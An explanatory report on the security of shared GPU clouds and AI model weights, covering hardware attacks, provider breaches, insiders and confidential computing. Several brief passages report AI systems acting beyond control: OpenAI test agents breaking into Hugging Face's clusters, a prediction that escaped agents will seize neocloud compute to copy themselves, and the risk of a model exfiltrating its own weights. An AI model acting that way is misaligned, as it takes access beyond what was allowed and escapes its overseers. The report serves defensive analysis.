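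The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the takeover worked on four cards with error correction on. The paper describes that result only for the A6000. The researchers rented the other three models from a cloud provider that did not let them turn error correction on, so a customer there could not have followed Nvidia's advice.

All these cards use GDDR6 memory. The chips that serve the largest models, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers. The GPUBreach paper noted that nobody had shown a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM, and this still seems to be true. In the GPUThor experiments, Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the one HBM card they tried, the A30. They also saw none on several GDDR cards, including the L4, L40 and A10, which are common in clouds.

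This is some reassurance, but not proof that server chips are safe. The researchers tested one gigabyte of memory on each of those cards, using patterns they had worked out for a different kind of memory. Two years ago, nobody had flipped a bit in GDDR6 on a GPU either. The GPUHammer paper cites earlier work in which other researchers used special test equipment to flip bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 accesses to a row. Nvidia also suggests in its security notice that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including Hopper, the generation of the H100.

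### What a neighbor can learn from timing

Giving each tenant a separate GPU removes the shared GPU memory that Rowhammer needs, but some information can still leak. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on one GPU and a spying program on another in the same server. The spying program only timed its own accesses to the host's memory, which took longer when the model was sending a lot of data there.

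They could estimate the length of each of the model's answers from these delays. The correlation between estimated and true lengths was 0.99, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. They could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% accuracy on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The spy never saw the text, but even a refusal can be sensitive, because it suggests that the neighbor asked for something the model's developer prohibits.

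The leak appeared under fairly narrow conditions, when the model continuously sent data to the host's memory because it was too large for its GPU or kept part of its work there for some other reason. A common set of serving software that sends data in bursts leaked too little information to be useful. The length estimates also failed in about a third of new trials, and detecting refusals works only if they are shorter than the model's answers.

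Partitions on a single GPU have leaked too. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhang and colleagues found that partitions created with Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU share one cache. They used this cache to send data from one partition to another on a commercial cloud, at up to 31 kilobits per second. This covert channel needs a cooperating program on each side, so an attacker can use it to get data out of a system they have already infected, but not to spy on one they haven't.

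Covert channels are much more useful for stealing keys than for stealing models. Song and colleagues also built one between separate GPUs that runs at 20 bits per second. At that speed, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 13 seconds to send, and a model with 27 billion one-byte weights would take more than 300 years. Sending the model would take almost three months even over the faster channel between partitions.

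The clerk who uses Claude shares hardware differently. Her request may run on the same chips as other people's, but those people send text and can't normally run their own programs on the chips, so they have no practical way to hammer the memory. They can still measure how quickly an answer arrives. Many AI services store the processed beginnings of recent prompts so they can respond faster to prompts that begin the same way. If customers share this store, a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text.

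*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) found seven providers, including OpenAI, that shared stored prompts between users. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them. An attacker can use the leak only to confirm a guess, so it works best on partly predictable text. Someone who knew the insurer's standard claim form might be able to test a few names in it, but could not recover a long medical history they knew nothing about. A provider can close the leak by keeping a separate store for each customer, though it then has to repeat some work.

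### A leak in a live cloud

Software barriers can fail in a live service even if the hardware works correctly. In October 2026, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported that code inside a virtual machine could repeatedly read small pieces of the host's memory. Yibelo showed this on the live service of Vercel, a cloud company, during a security contest that Vercel ran.

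Yibelo also crashed a host and took control of one, but only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said nobody in the contest had read a customer's files or secrets. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. To exploit it, an attacker must already be running code in a virtual machine, which in a cloud can mean being a customer.

Vercel's setup was stricter than most. Each customer's code ran in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, on whole servers that Vercel rented from Amazon. The flaw was in the host's kernel, which ran beneath all the virtual machines, and pwn.ai found no mistake in how Vercel had configured its setup. Vercel pointed out that almost every large cloud relies on the same part of Linux to separate its customers.

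Yibelo had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model he called the main "reasoning engine" of the research. If models keep making such flaws easier to find, providers should expect more discoveries. The same models can also help researchers find flaws before attackers do, as happened here.

### What SemiAnalysis found at AI clouds

The most detailed public look at isolation in AI clouds is *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and data center industries and rates GPU clouds. Between April and July 2026, its analysts tested 32 clusters (groups of linked servers) from 25 providers. They looked for outdated software and wrong settings, used weaknesses that were already public, and discovered no new flaws.

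In the worst case, a provider had put several tenants under one shared management system, against the software's instructions. Much of the software was more than two years old. The analysts could see details of other tenants, and in an afternoon they built an attack that let one tenant run code in another's environment. They demonstrated it between two accounts of their own, and the provider fixed the problem after months of reminders.

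One of the real tenants on that system was a company that sells access to open-weight models. Its customers had probably never heard of the underlying cloud or the other tenants. Nanos and colleagues warn that an intruder there could have read the customers' prompts and perhaps changed the answers. If a customer was using an agent that runs commands without asking for approval, a changed answer could have given the intruder control of that customer's computer.

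Another provider gave each tenant a page for monitoring its machines. The page hid other tenants' data, but the key it used could read every tenant's data. The analysts found usage figures, project names and other technical details from banks, telecom companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. A spy could use these details to learn which organizations were using the cloud and how their systems were set up, though the details did not include the tenants' documents.

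Network mistakes exposed even customers that had servers to themselves. On one cluster's internal network, wrong settings let the analysts list 532 machines and connections, some with other customers' names in them. On another, the analysts could see 80 machines they should not have seen, while their own four machines could not reach one another.

In the SemiAnalysis tests, several providers had not fixed a flaw called NVIDIAScape, which the security company Wiz made public in 2025, although Nvidia had long since released a fix. The flaw is in Nvidia's software for using GPUs from containers, and it lets a malicious container take over the machine it runs on. In these tests that machine was virtual, so an attacker would still have had to break out of it to reach the rest of the server. The analysts didn't try to do this. A provider that relied on containers alone would have exposed the whole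 server.

The article concentrates on alarming examples, so it is a poor guide to how common each problem is. SemiAnalysis also sells research on these companies, and a dramatic story draws attention to its ratings. One provider said it left out a network security setting in the rush to prepare the test machines, so its paying customers may have had better protection. Other providers may have been more careful than usual because they knew a reviewer was coming. Still, the analysts report that providers either confirmed fixes in writing or had them verified, so the problems were probably real.

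The findings also qualify the case for central patching, since some neoclouds evidently don't keep their machines up to date. A provider's size and reputation helped only partly. Microsoft's cloud passed all four version checks in one comparison but ran an Nvidia driver older than the minimum version in two other environments. An insurer that moves from its own poorly maintained server to a poorly maintained cloud gains little security, and it now shares hardware with other customers.

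Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a different lesson in a post reproduced in *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). He predicted that the next AI agents to escape their developer's control would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. On this view, the chips are a target for their computing power, even if they hold no valuable data.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

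No publicly documented case shows a real attacker using Rowhammer or a hardware side channel against another cloud tenant. Researchers ran some of the experiments on commercial clouds, but they attacked their own accounts or stopped before reaching anyone else's data. When PwnEscape became public, there were also no reports of real attacks through it.

One reason may be that easier methods work. To use a hardware flaw against a chosen company, an attacker has to get onto the same machine, find a card or processor with the right weakness, and then wait for something valuable to pass through. Someone who steals the company's cloud key, as the thieves behind the LiteLLM attack did to many organizations, can skip these steps.

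The absence of known cases is better evidence against some attacks than against others. Rowhammer can cause corrected memory errors and GPU crashes that a provider could notice, though it might blame them on aging hardware. An attacker who only times accesses to their own memory leaves almost nothing in the victim's logs. If an intelligence agency had used such a timing leak against a cloud tenant, the public might well not know.

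Software barriers have failed in real incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. According to Nanos and colleagues, they got in through a service that processes files from the public, and within about 13 hours they had administrator rights on several of the company's clusters. The agents did not need a hardware flaw because the barriers behind the shared service were weak. No rule on the affected cluster blocked containers with excessive privileges.

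### Defenses and their costs

Error correction is still worth turning on. OSG (2026), a group that supports shared computing for researchers, repeated in its August alert that error correction had stopped GPUHammer and GPUBreach. It also makes GPUThor much slower. On workstation cards, it takes about 6% of the memory (3 of an A6000's 48 gigabytes) and slows some work by up to 10%. A tenant whose model barely fits may resent losing the memory. But a tenant who turns error correction off on a shared card also puts the other tenants at risk, so the provider has good reason to decide for everyone.

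Providers can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors. GPUThor cautions that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that wrongly repaired data never triggers the GPU's mechanism for retiring bad rows. Stronger error correction would catch more errors, but would use more memory and slow the chip further. Newer memory designs can count how often each row is used and refresh its neighbors in time. Nobody has yet measured well how much these designs would slow a GPU, and they can't be added to cards already in data centers.

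Song and colleagues found two defenses against the timing leak between GPUs. With either one, the spy could do no better than guess. A provider can place tenants so that their traffic goes through separate memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to memory. Alternatively, the serving software can make its memory use look the same whatever the model is doing. The first option probably slows the system less, but it limits how many tenants can share a server, which reduces the benefit of sharing.

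Patches are harder to install than to obtain, because a new host kernel usually means restarting the server, and a tenant in the middle of a long training run will not want to stop. The fix for PwnEscape is also only partial. The engineer who wrote it called it "a defence in depth measure", one layer of protection among several.

Renting a whole machine removes more of these risks than any other defense, because no other tenant's programs can use the same processor, memory or GPU. The largest AI companies already insist on renting physical servers without the provider's virtual machines, and according to Nanos and colleagues, they generally give the provider only read-only access to its own systems. This is expensive for small customers. A typical AI server has eight GPUs, so an insurer that needs one would have to pay for seven more. It could instead use Claude through Anthropic's API and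 share the hardware only with people who can't normally run programs on it.

Even when a server has only one tenant at a time, a hostile tenant may be able to use it to attack the next one. Many AI servers contain a network card that is a small computer with its own operating system, and providers often use it to enforce the separation between customers. Wiping the server's disks doesn't wipe the card. SemiAnalysis found at least one server from which a tenant could reach the card. If a tenant altered the card's software, the changes could remain for the next tenant unless the provider reinstalled that software between rentals.

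Confidential computing can protect data even on a shared machine, although someone with physical access to the server can defeat some versions of it. None of these measures helps if an intruder gets into the provider's control plane.

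## What if the provider is breached or an insider turns?

An intruder who reaches a provider's control plane may be able to open many customers' accounts, however well those customers secure their own systems. This happened to Microsoft in 2023, when spies used a stolen key to read email at 22 organizations. The key could have opened almost any mailbox on the service. Researchers have since found flaws in Microsoft's cloud with a similarly wide reach, apparently before any attacker did. Insiders can do similar damage using access their employer gave them.

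Such breaches are too rare to show up clearly in insurance claims, so the evidence comes from a handful of cases, mostly at Microsoft. Microsoft isn't necessarily worse than its competitors, because governments' heavy reliance on it attracts both spies and researchers, and other providers may have had breaches that nobody noticed or disclosed.

### One key for many tenants

When the insurance clerk logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system checks her password and issues a token, a short digital pass that her laptop presents to other services. Those services accept the token in place of her password if it carries a valid signature, which the identity system makes with a secret signing key. Anyone with that key can sign a token in the clerk's name, or in her boss's, without touching either person's laptop. A code sent to her phone doesn't prevent this, because the services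 treat the forged token as proof that she has already logged in.

A flaw in the provider's administrative software can have the same effect. If the software doesn't properly check which tenant a command comes from, one tenant may be able to issue commands as another. An insurer with its own server also has a signing key and an administrator account, but a thief who steals them gets only that insurer's files.

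Some attackers have sought this kind of access for years. Google linked the group behind the 2023 breach to attackers who broke into Google in 2009 and into RSA, a company whose devices generate login codes, in 2011. At Google, they wanted to know where the company kept the code for its login system, which engineers had written it, and how the company managed its keys.

### The stolen Microsoft key

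The fullest public account of a provider-level breach is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government had set up the Board, a panel of officials and private security experts, to investigate major cyber incidents. It interviewed 20 organizations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558, and investigators believe they work for the Chinese government. In May 2023 the group began signing its own tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and intended only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses. Companies and government agencies had a separate identity system, but customers had asked for one list of valid keys covering both systems. Microsoft provided the list without adequately updating the code that was supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart, so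 its business email service accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could get into essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, but it used that access selectively. Microsoft counted 22 compromised organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and some of the accounts belonged to staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It may have started earlier, but no one can now establish when, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

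The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On June 15, its security staff saw odd activity in its mail systems, and the next day an alert they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft that Friday. The alert relied on a log of which emails users had opened. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium license, so other customers had little chance of noticing the intrusion.

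Microsoft at first suspected a stolen password or an infected device, and took about ten days to realize that someone else was using its key. It then moved quickly, and by June 27 it had invalidated the key and cleared the credentials derived from it. Almost immediately, it saw the group using deceptive emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that the key no longer worked. Customers didn't have to install anything, but only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, so they had to wait for the company to tell them.

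### Why the Board called it preventable

Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. The company replaced the keys for business accounts automatically but replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021 it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether because the manual process had contributed to a major outage, and this left the 2016 key in force. Microsoft also had no automatic warning for keys that had grown too old.

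The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion at Microsoft "should never have occurred." Other large cloud providers already had protections that Microsoft lacked, so the board's verdict did not rest on hindsight alone. The board also described a company culture that put too little weight on security investment and risk management.

When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key as it was being created and an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 the company wrote in a blog post that the most likely source was a crash dump, a file a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the post until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

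Microsoft suspects a connection to a 2021 break-in, though it has no specific evidence for this either. In that break-in, the same group entered Microsoft's corporate network through the laptop of an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought. If the theory is right, the attackers reached 22 organizations' email by starting from one infected laptop, and strong protection around the data centers would not have stopped them.

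The Board also noted that cloud providers don't always disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help. Customers then can't judge how often their provider makes serious mistakes. This supports the earlier suspicion that SharePoint Online's clean public record could be partly due to undisclosed flaws.

### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would stop charging extra for important security logs, and that November it started the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, reported "significant effort" to remove aging technology and improve basic security. Robert Joyce sat on the Board that had criticized the company, so his assessment carries more weight than Microsoft's own praise would, though he gave it only two weeks after the Board finished its review.

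In 2024 Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. That September it reported that its consumer and business identity systems now created and replaced their signing keys automatically, inside hardware designed to stop anyone from copying them out. If this works as described, repeating the 2023 theft would be much harder. However, the evidence for most of these changes comes from Microsoft, and outside scrutiny has weakened. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

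### Flaws that researchers found first

In July 2025 the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra, the identity service that Microsoft's business customers use. Microsoft's services had undocumented tokens for acting on a user's behalf, and an old interface did not properly check which organization a token came from. An attacker could have impersonated almost any user in almost any organization's tenant, including administrators with full control of it. They could also have read a tenant's user records without leaving a trace in that tenant's logs.

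The flaw could have allowed a mass takeover of Microsoft's business customers, but Mollema tried the attack only on test tenants he had access to. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of his report and said it had found no sign of abuse. But the flaw involved the same kind of mistake as in 2023, a service that accepted a token it should have rejected, and it was still there more than a year and a half after the Secure Future Initiative began.

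In July 2026, Wiz disclosed another flaw, this one in CosmosDB, a Microsoft database service with an estimated several thousand customers. Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026) reported that an attacker could have remotely compromised any of those customers. Companies use CosmosDB to store data for chatbots, among other things, and Microsoft uses it for its own AI assistant, Copilot. An organization could therefore have been exposed through Copilot even if it had never heard of CosmosDB. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and found "no evidence of customer impact".

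Wiz belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which competes with Microsoft for cloud customers, so it benefits if the flaw looks dramatic. But independent researchers called the flaw serious in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. One of them, Karl Fosaaen of the security firm NetSPI, cautioned that researchers find flaws like this from time to time across cloud services. Wiz had found a similar one in CosmosDB in 2021.

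A provider's statement that it found no evidence of abuse is only as reliable as its records. Microsoft searched its logs for signs that someone had used the Entra flaw and found none, which is encouraging, but customers could not repeat the search. In 2023, Microsoft could identify hundreds of victims from its logs, but they lacked the evidence needed to explain the theft of the key.

### Flaws that attackers found first

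Two attacks on Microsoft's cloud came to light in November 2026. One exploited Azure API Management, a gateway that controls access to a customer's online services and often stores their passwords and keys. According to *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (Zorz, 2026), Microsoft identified the problem on November 18 and fixed it the next day. The victims include the Norwegian energy companies Equinor and Skagerak Energi.

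The flaw affected only the service's older "Classic" tiers. Customers were at risk if they had not set up Microsoft's recommended network protection, or if they kept their secrets in the gateway instead of in Microsoft's separate key vault. The risk therefore came partly from the provider's flaw and partly from a common kind of customer configuration mistake.

Microsoft's repair did not cancel the stolen credentials. Each customer had to find out which credentials its gateway held, replace them and check whether a thief had already used them. Norway's National Security Authority advised everyone using the service to assume that their secrets were compromised. But customers had little information. iTnews' *Have I Been Pwned pwned by exploited Azure flaw?* reported that Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned, called the notice he received from Microsoft "infuriatingly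 vague". As in the LiteLLM attack, the thieves wanted a gateway's stored keys, but this time the weakness was in a service that the provider ran.

The other attack exposed much less. Entra Connect Health is a cloud service that monitors the login systems organizations run on their own premises. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data*, reported that Microsoft introduced a flaw in the service on July 23, discovered it on November 9 and fixed it ten days later. Intruders could read but not change information such as tenant names, countries and administrators' email addresses. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*, pointed out that this raises the risk of phishing. A list of who administers which organization would help an attacker send those people convincing fake messages from Microsoft.

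In both cases Microsoft could fix the vulnerability for everyone at once, but only after noticing it. The flaw in Connect Health went undiscovered for more than three months.

### The Air Force's Cloud One

A reported breach involving the US Air Force's Cloud One platform is harder to judge because almost everything known about it comes from anonymous sources. The platform combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. It runs scores of applications, including one that collects air defense radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites.

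Three people told Reuters that hackers had breached the US Air Force's Cloud One platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of them said the breach was discovered in the month or so before the story, during a system upgrade. Only one source said the hackers had exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane. That person compared the control plane to a universal remote, which intruders could in theory use to check the status of aircraft or track shipments of spare parts. Nobody has confirmed that they did. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole any data, and the Air Force declined to discuss specific systems.

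A day later the Associated Press quoted another anonymous source, in a story Salina Post ran as *New details on the hack of the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). The source said that the hackers had got in early in 2026, that the breach was "a minor nuisance" and that it had not affected classified or mission-critical systems. The dates in the two stories don't directly contradict each other. If both are right, the intruders may have had most of a year before anyone found them, which would make "minor nuisance" harder to believe without knowing what they could reach.

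The evidence of disruption is stronger. Three people told Reuters that the Air Force had paused the transfer of back-office applications to Cloud One. The Straits Times also reported that the discovery led to a block on updates to applications already on the platform, just as the technology industry was disclosing a new batch of serious flaws. The response to the breach seems to have stopped fast central patching, which is one of the main reasons to use such a platform.

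Cloud One also shows the limits of spreading work over several providers. The Air Force used four, but it put one shared platform on top. Neither story reports that the hackers breached Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle or Alphabet, and they may not have needed to if they did reach the platform's control plane.

### Insiders at the provider and the developer

Insiders can steal information without breaking in. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had legitimate access to confidential documents about the company's AI data centers, and from May 2022 he uploaded them to a personal account. They described Google's AI chips, the servers built around them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founding another.

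The US Justice Department charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. In 2025 it expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

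According to the original indictment, Google discovered most of the uploads in December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investor event in Beijing. By then, about 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google is one of the world's largest technology companies and had software to watch for this kind of theft, so a smaller AI company or neocloud probably would not have caught him sooner.

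Ding was not convicted of taking a trained model. The documents could help a competitor build better data centers, but the competitor would still have to buy or make the chips. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have enough hardware.

Engineers who maintain a provider's systems can be a risk even if they never take a document home. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Because these engineers could not legally handle the department's sensitive data, they sent instructions to "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the commands for them. The escorts often had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. One escort said they were trusting the engineers not to be malicious but could not really tell.

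ProPublica documented a formal control that might well have failed against a skilled saboteur, but it did not identify any spying through this arrangement. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's cloud within days of the article, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review. The practice had gone on for nearly a decade, which suggests that even a customer as powerful as the Pentagon may know little about who maintains its cloud.

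An organization that runs its own servers has insiders too. A small insurer may have a single technician who knows every password and whom nobody monitors. A large provider can require two people to approve a risky command and can keep records that neither can delete. Moving to the cloud adds the provider's staff to the people the insurer must trust and removes few of the insurer's own staff. But the added people are probably better supervised than the technician, at least where the provider's rules work as intended.

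### Guarding model weights

An AI developer has to protect its weights from all these people, from foreign spies to its own staff. The standard reference on how to do so is a 2024 report by RAND, an American policy research organization, which calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, Irregular. For each one, the researchers estimated whether attackers of different strengths could carry it out.

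RAND defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop. The resources in the table are approximate upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker that the defenses should stop | People, time and money |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, $10,000 |
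| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts for several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts for a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts for years, $1 billion |

RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems and let fewer people access the weights. Every additional system has its own administrators, software and network connections, and the weights are only as safe as the worst-protected copy. A developer can also afford more protection per site with two sites than with twenty.

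Concentration also makes it practical to limit how fast data can leave the system. This works because a model's weights are far larger than the text it produces. Suppose a guarded system holds a model with two trillion one-byte weights, and its only outgoing connection is limited to 10 megabits per second. That connection could carry roughly 200,000 words of text every second, but copying the weights over it would take more than 18 days, even if the thief used all of it. If an alarm stopped the copying on the second day, the thief would have about a tenth of the file. The limit works against insiders as well as outsiders. But like the slow covert channels between GPUs, the connection could still leak something as short as a signing key.

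Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must approve certain actions. These measures were part of a security standard that was not designed to stop state agencies or the most sophisticated insiders.

Few AI developers seem to be close to the upper levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 and were working toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She acknowledged that no public data confirm this. If the estimate is right, a determined state agency could probably steal most developers' weights. SL3 was not designed to stop attackers like Storm-0558, which has two decades of experience and an interest in login systems.

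In 2024, RAND judged that reaching SL5 would take years of work and help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for AI data centers. It calls for standards that developers can update and that interfere as little as possible with their work. Limiting interference matters because a developer racing its competitors may be reluctant to lock its researchers out of its best model. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, describes security teams at AI companies as trying to improve protection without slowing development.

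The same article lists the possibility that an AI system copies its own weights out and spreads without a human thief, while RAND's levels describe human attackers. Limiting outgoing data would also slow down a model, but screening employees would not, and an agent that writes and runs code inside the company may have more access than most of the staff.

### Do fewer copies make a bigger target?

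One objection to RAND's advice is that attackers will concentrate on whichever sites are left. Suppose each of *n* sites has the same yearly chance *p* of having its copy of the weights stolen, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets the weights from at least one site is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten sites and a 2% risk at each, that is about 18% a year. With two sites, it is about 4%. The extra attention would have to raise the risk at each of the two sites to almost 10% for the total risk to match that of ten sites.

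That seems unlikely, because each copy is worth the same to a thief no matter how many exist. An agency that wants Claude's weights already has reason to attack the weakest site that holds them. Closing the weaker sites would force it to attack stronger ones.

The sites are not really independent, though. If one stolen administrator password gives access to all ten, the risk was never much higher than for a single site, so closing eight of them reduces it little. Closing sites helps more when they have different operators. Anthropic's use of several clouds protects its customers from an outage at any one of them, but each cloud also adds another staff and another control plane that could expose the weights.

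The objection is stronger when several developers use the same provider. A building that holds weights from two or three leading companies is worth more to a thief than one that holds a single company's. Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 while Anthropic had access to capacity, may be such a place. Sharing a provider is safer if each developer can keep the provider from accessing its weights.

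A second objection is that nobody can recall a stolen copy. Microsoft cut off the intruders by invalidating the stolen signing key, but a developer that discovers its weights were stolen can't disable the thief's copy, add new safeguards to it, or ban the people who use it. This makes prevention more important than detection, and is mainly a reason to have fewer copies. But it also means a developer with only two sites can't treat a breach at one as a partial loss, because the thief has the whole model.

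The loss from a stolen model shrinks as better models appear, particularly if some of those have open weights. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the leading Chinese models known to the public are already available to anyone. RAND's argument doesn't apply to those models because there is nothing left to steal.

The argument also doesn't carry over to customers' data. Spreading out copies of a model only adds places to steal the same secret from, but each hospital's patient records are a separate secret. If ten hospitals each run their own server with a 2% yearly risk of a breach, one of them will lose its records every five years on average. If all ten use a provider with a 2% yearly risk of a breach that exposes everyone, the average loss is the same, but all ten lose their records at once, every fifty years on average. A provider with a quarter of that risk would lower the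 average loss, but a breach would still expose all ten.

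## Can a cloud keep its own operator out?

A cloud can only partly keep its own operator out. Confidential computing can stop most administrators and intruders who work remotely from reading what customers run, as long as the hardware has no unpatched flaw. It can't reliably stop someone who opens the server. Since 2025, researchers have broken its main versions with equipment costing less than $1,000, and in one case less than 50 euros.

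It is meant to stop an intruder or employee who controls the machine underneath the customer's software. It also wouldn't have stopped the 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's customers, because the forged tokens made the thieves look like the owners of the mailboxes.

### How a machine is sealed

On a confidential server, the processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that it never exposes to the provider's software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of this protection, explains that the hardware also detects attempts to tamper with the memory. Intel's equivalent is TDX.

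The customer still needs proof that a remote machine works this way, since a dishonest provider could run an ordinary server and lie about it. Attestation, a signed hardware report of what software a machine is running, is meant to provide that proof. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software inside, a number that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a key that depends on a secret built into the chip. The chip's maker vouches for the key with a certificate.

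Suppose the insurer wants to process encrypted medical claims on a rented server. It keeps the decryption key on its own premises and sends the server a random number, which the report must include so that the provider can't reuse an old report. If the report's signature is valid and its fingerprint matches the software the insurer expected, the insurer sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the sealed machine. If either check fails, the insurer withholds the key, and the provider can't read the data. A developer could protect its model weights on another company's premises in the same way.

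Nvidia has offered a confidential mode for its GPUs since the H100. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the GPU signs its own report and the customer compares it with the values expected for a genuine chip in that mode. Data passing between the processor and the GPU is encrypted. But the GPU needs a confidential processor beside it, which *C8s* (2026) calls the "attestation trust anchor". An attacker who can forge the processor's report may therefore also be able to bypass the GPU's protection.

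### One private prompt

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too hard for the model on a phone or laptop. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) took apart Apple's software and found that proofreading ran on the device but summarizing an email used the cloud. Users aren't told where a request runs, and no setting keeps everything on the device.

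The phone first needs proof that it may use the service. An identity server, which can identify the clerk, signs a token without seeing its contents, so nobody can later link the token to her. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens, one for each request. A load balancer, which spreads work among the servers, then sends the phone a short list of them. The load balancer can't identify her, so it can't steer her to a compromised server.

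The phone checks the servers' attestation against a public log of approved software and encrypts the email so that only servers that pass can read it. A relay run by another company carries the request and can see the phone's internet address but not the email. One server decrypts the email, writes the summary, sends it back and deletes the data. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so Apple's engineers can't look inside them even during an outage.

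Dittmar and colleagues found that the running service was less strict than this design. They could use a one-time token two to five times, and tokens from a different Mac also worked. The servers didn't check the signature on the longer-lived token, although Apple's published code includes that check. None of this let the researchers read anyone's email, but it showed that a company's servers can behave differently from their documentation, even when the company has published an unusual amount about them.

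### What the operator still sees and controls

Sealing a server hides the email, but the operator can still see when encrypted traffic arrives, how much there is and how long the server takes to process it. Apple's load balancers also see which model a request needs. The size of an encrypted answer can reveal roughly how long the text is, and the timing experiments between GPUs showed that length can hint at whether a model refused.

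Timing can also weaken anonymity. NCC Group, a security consultancy hired by Google, reviewed Google's equivalent of Apple's system in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). The reviewers found that timing differences in the relay might, under particular conditions, reveal who sent a request, but rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users adds enough noise to prevent it.

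The operator can also switch the machines off. Designers of confidential systems usually don't try to prevent this, because encryption can't stop an owner from shutting down a server. SpaceX could end Anthropic's lease even if it had no way to read the data on the servers.

An operator that writes the software can also release a new version that copies prompts. Apple's public log makes this harder to do secretly. Phones reject software that isn't in the log, and Apple promises to publish every production version for inspection. But researchers can't rebuild the programs from source code to confirm that they match, so they would have to find a hidden change in the compiled program.

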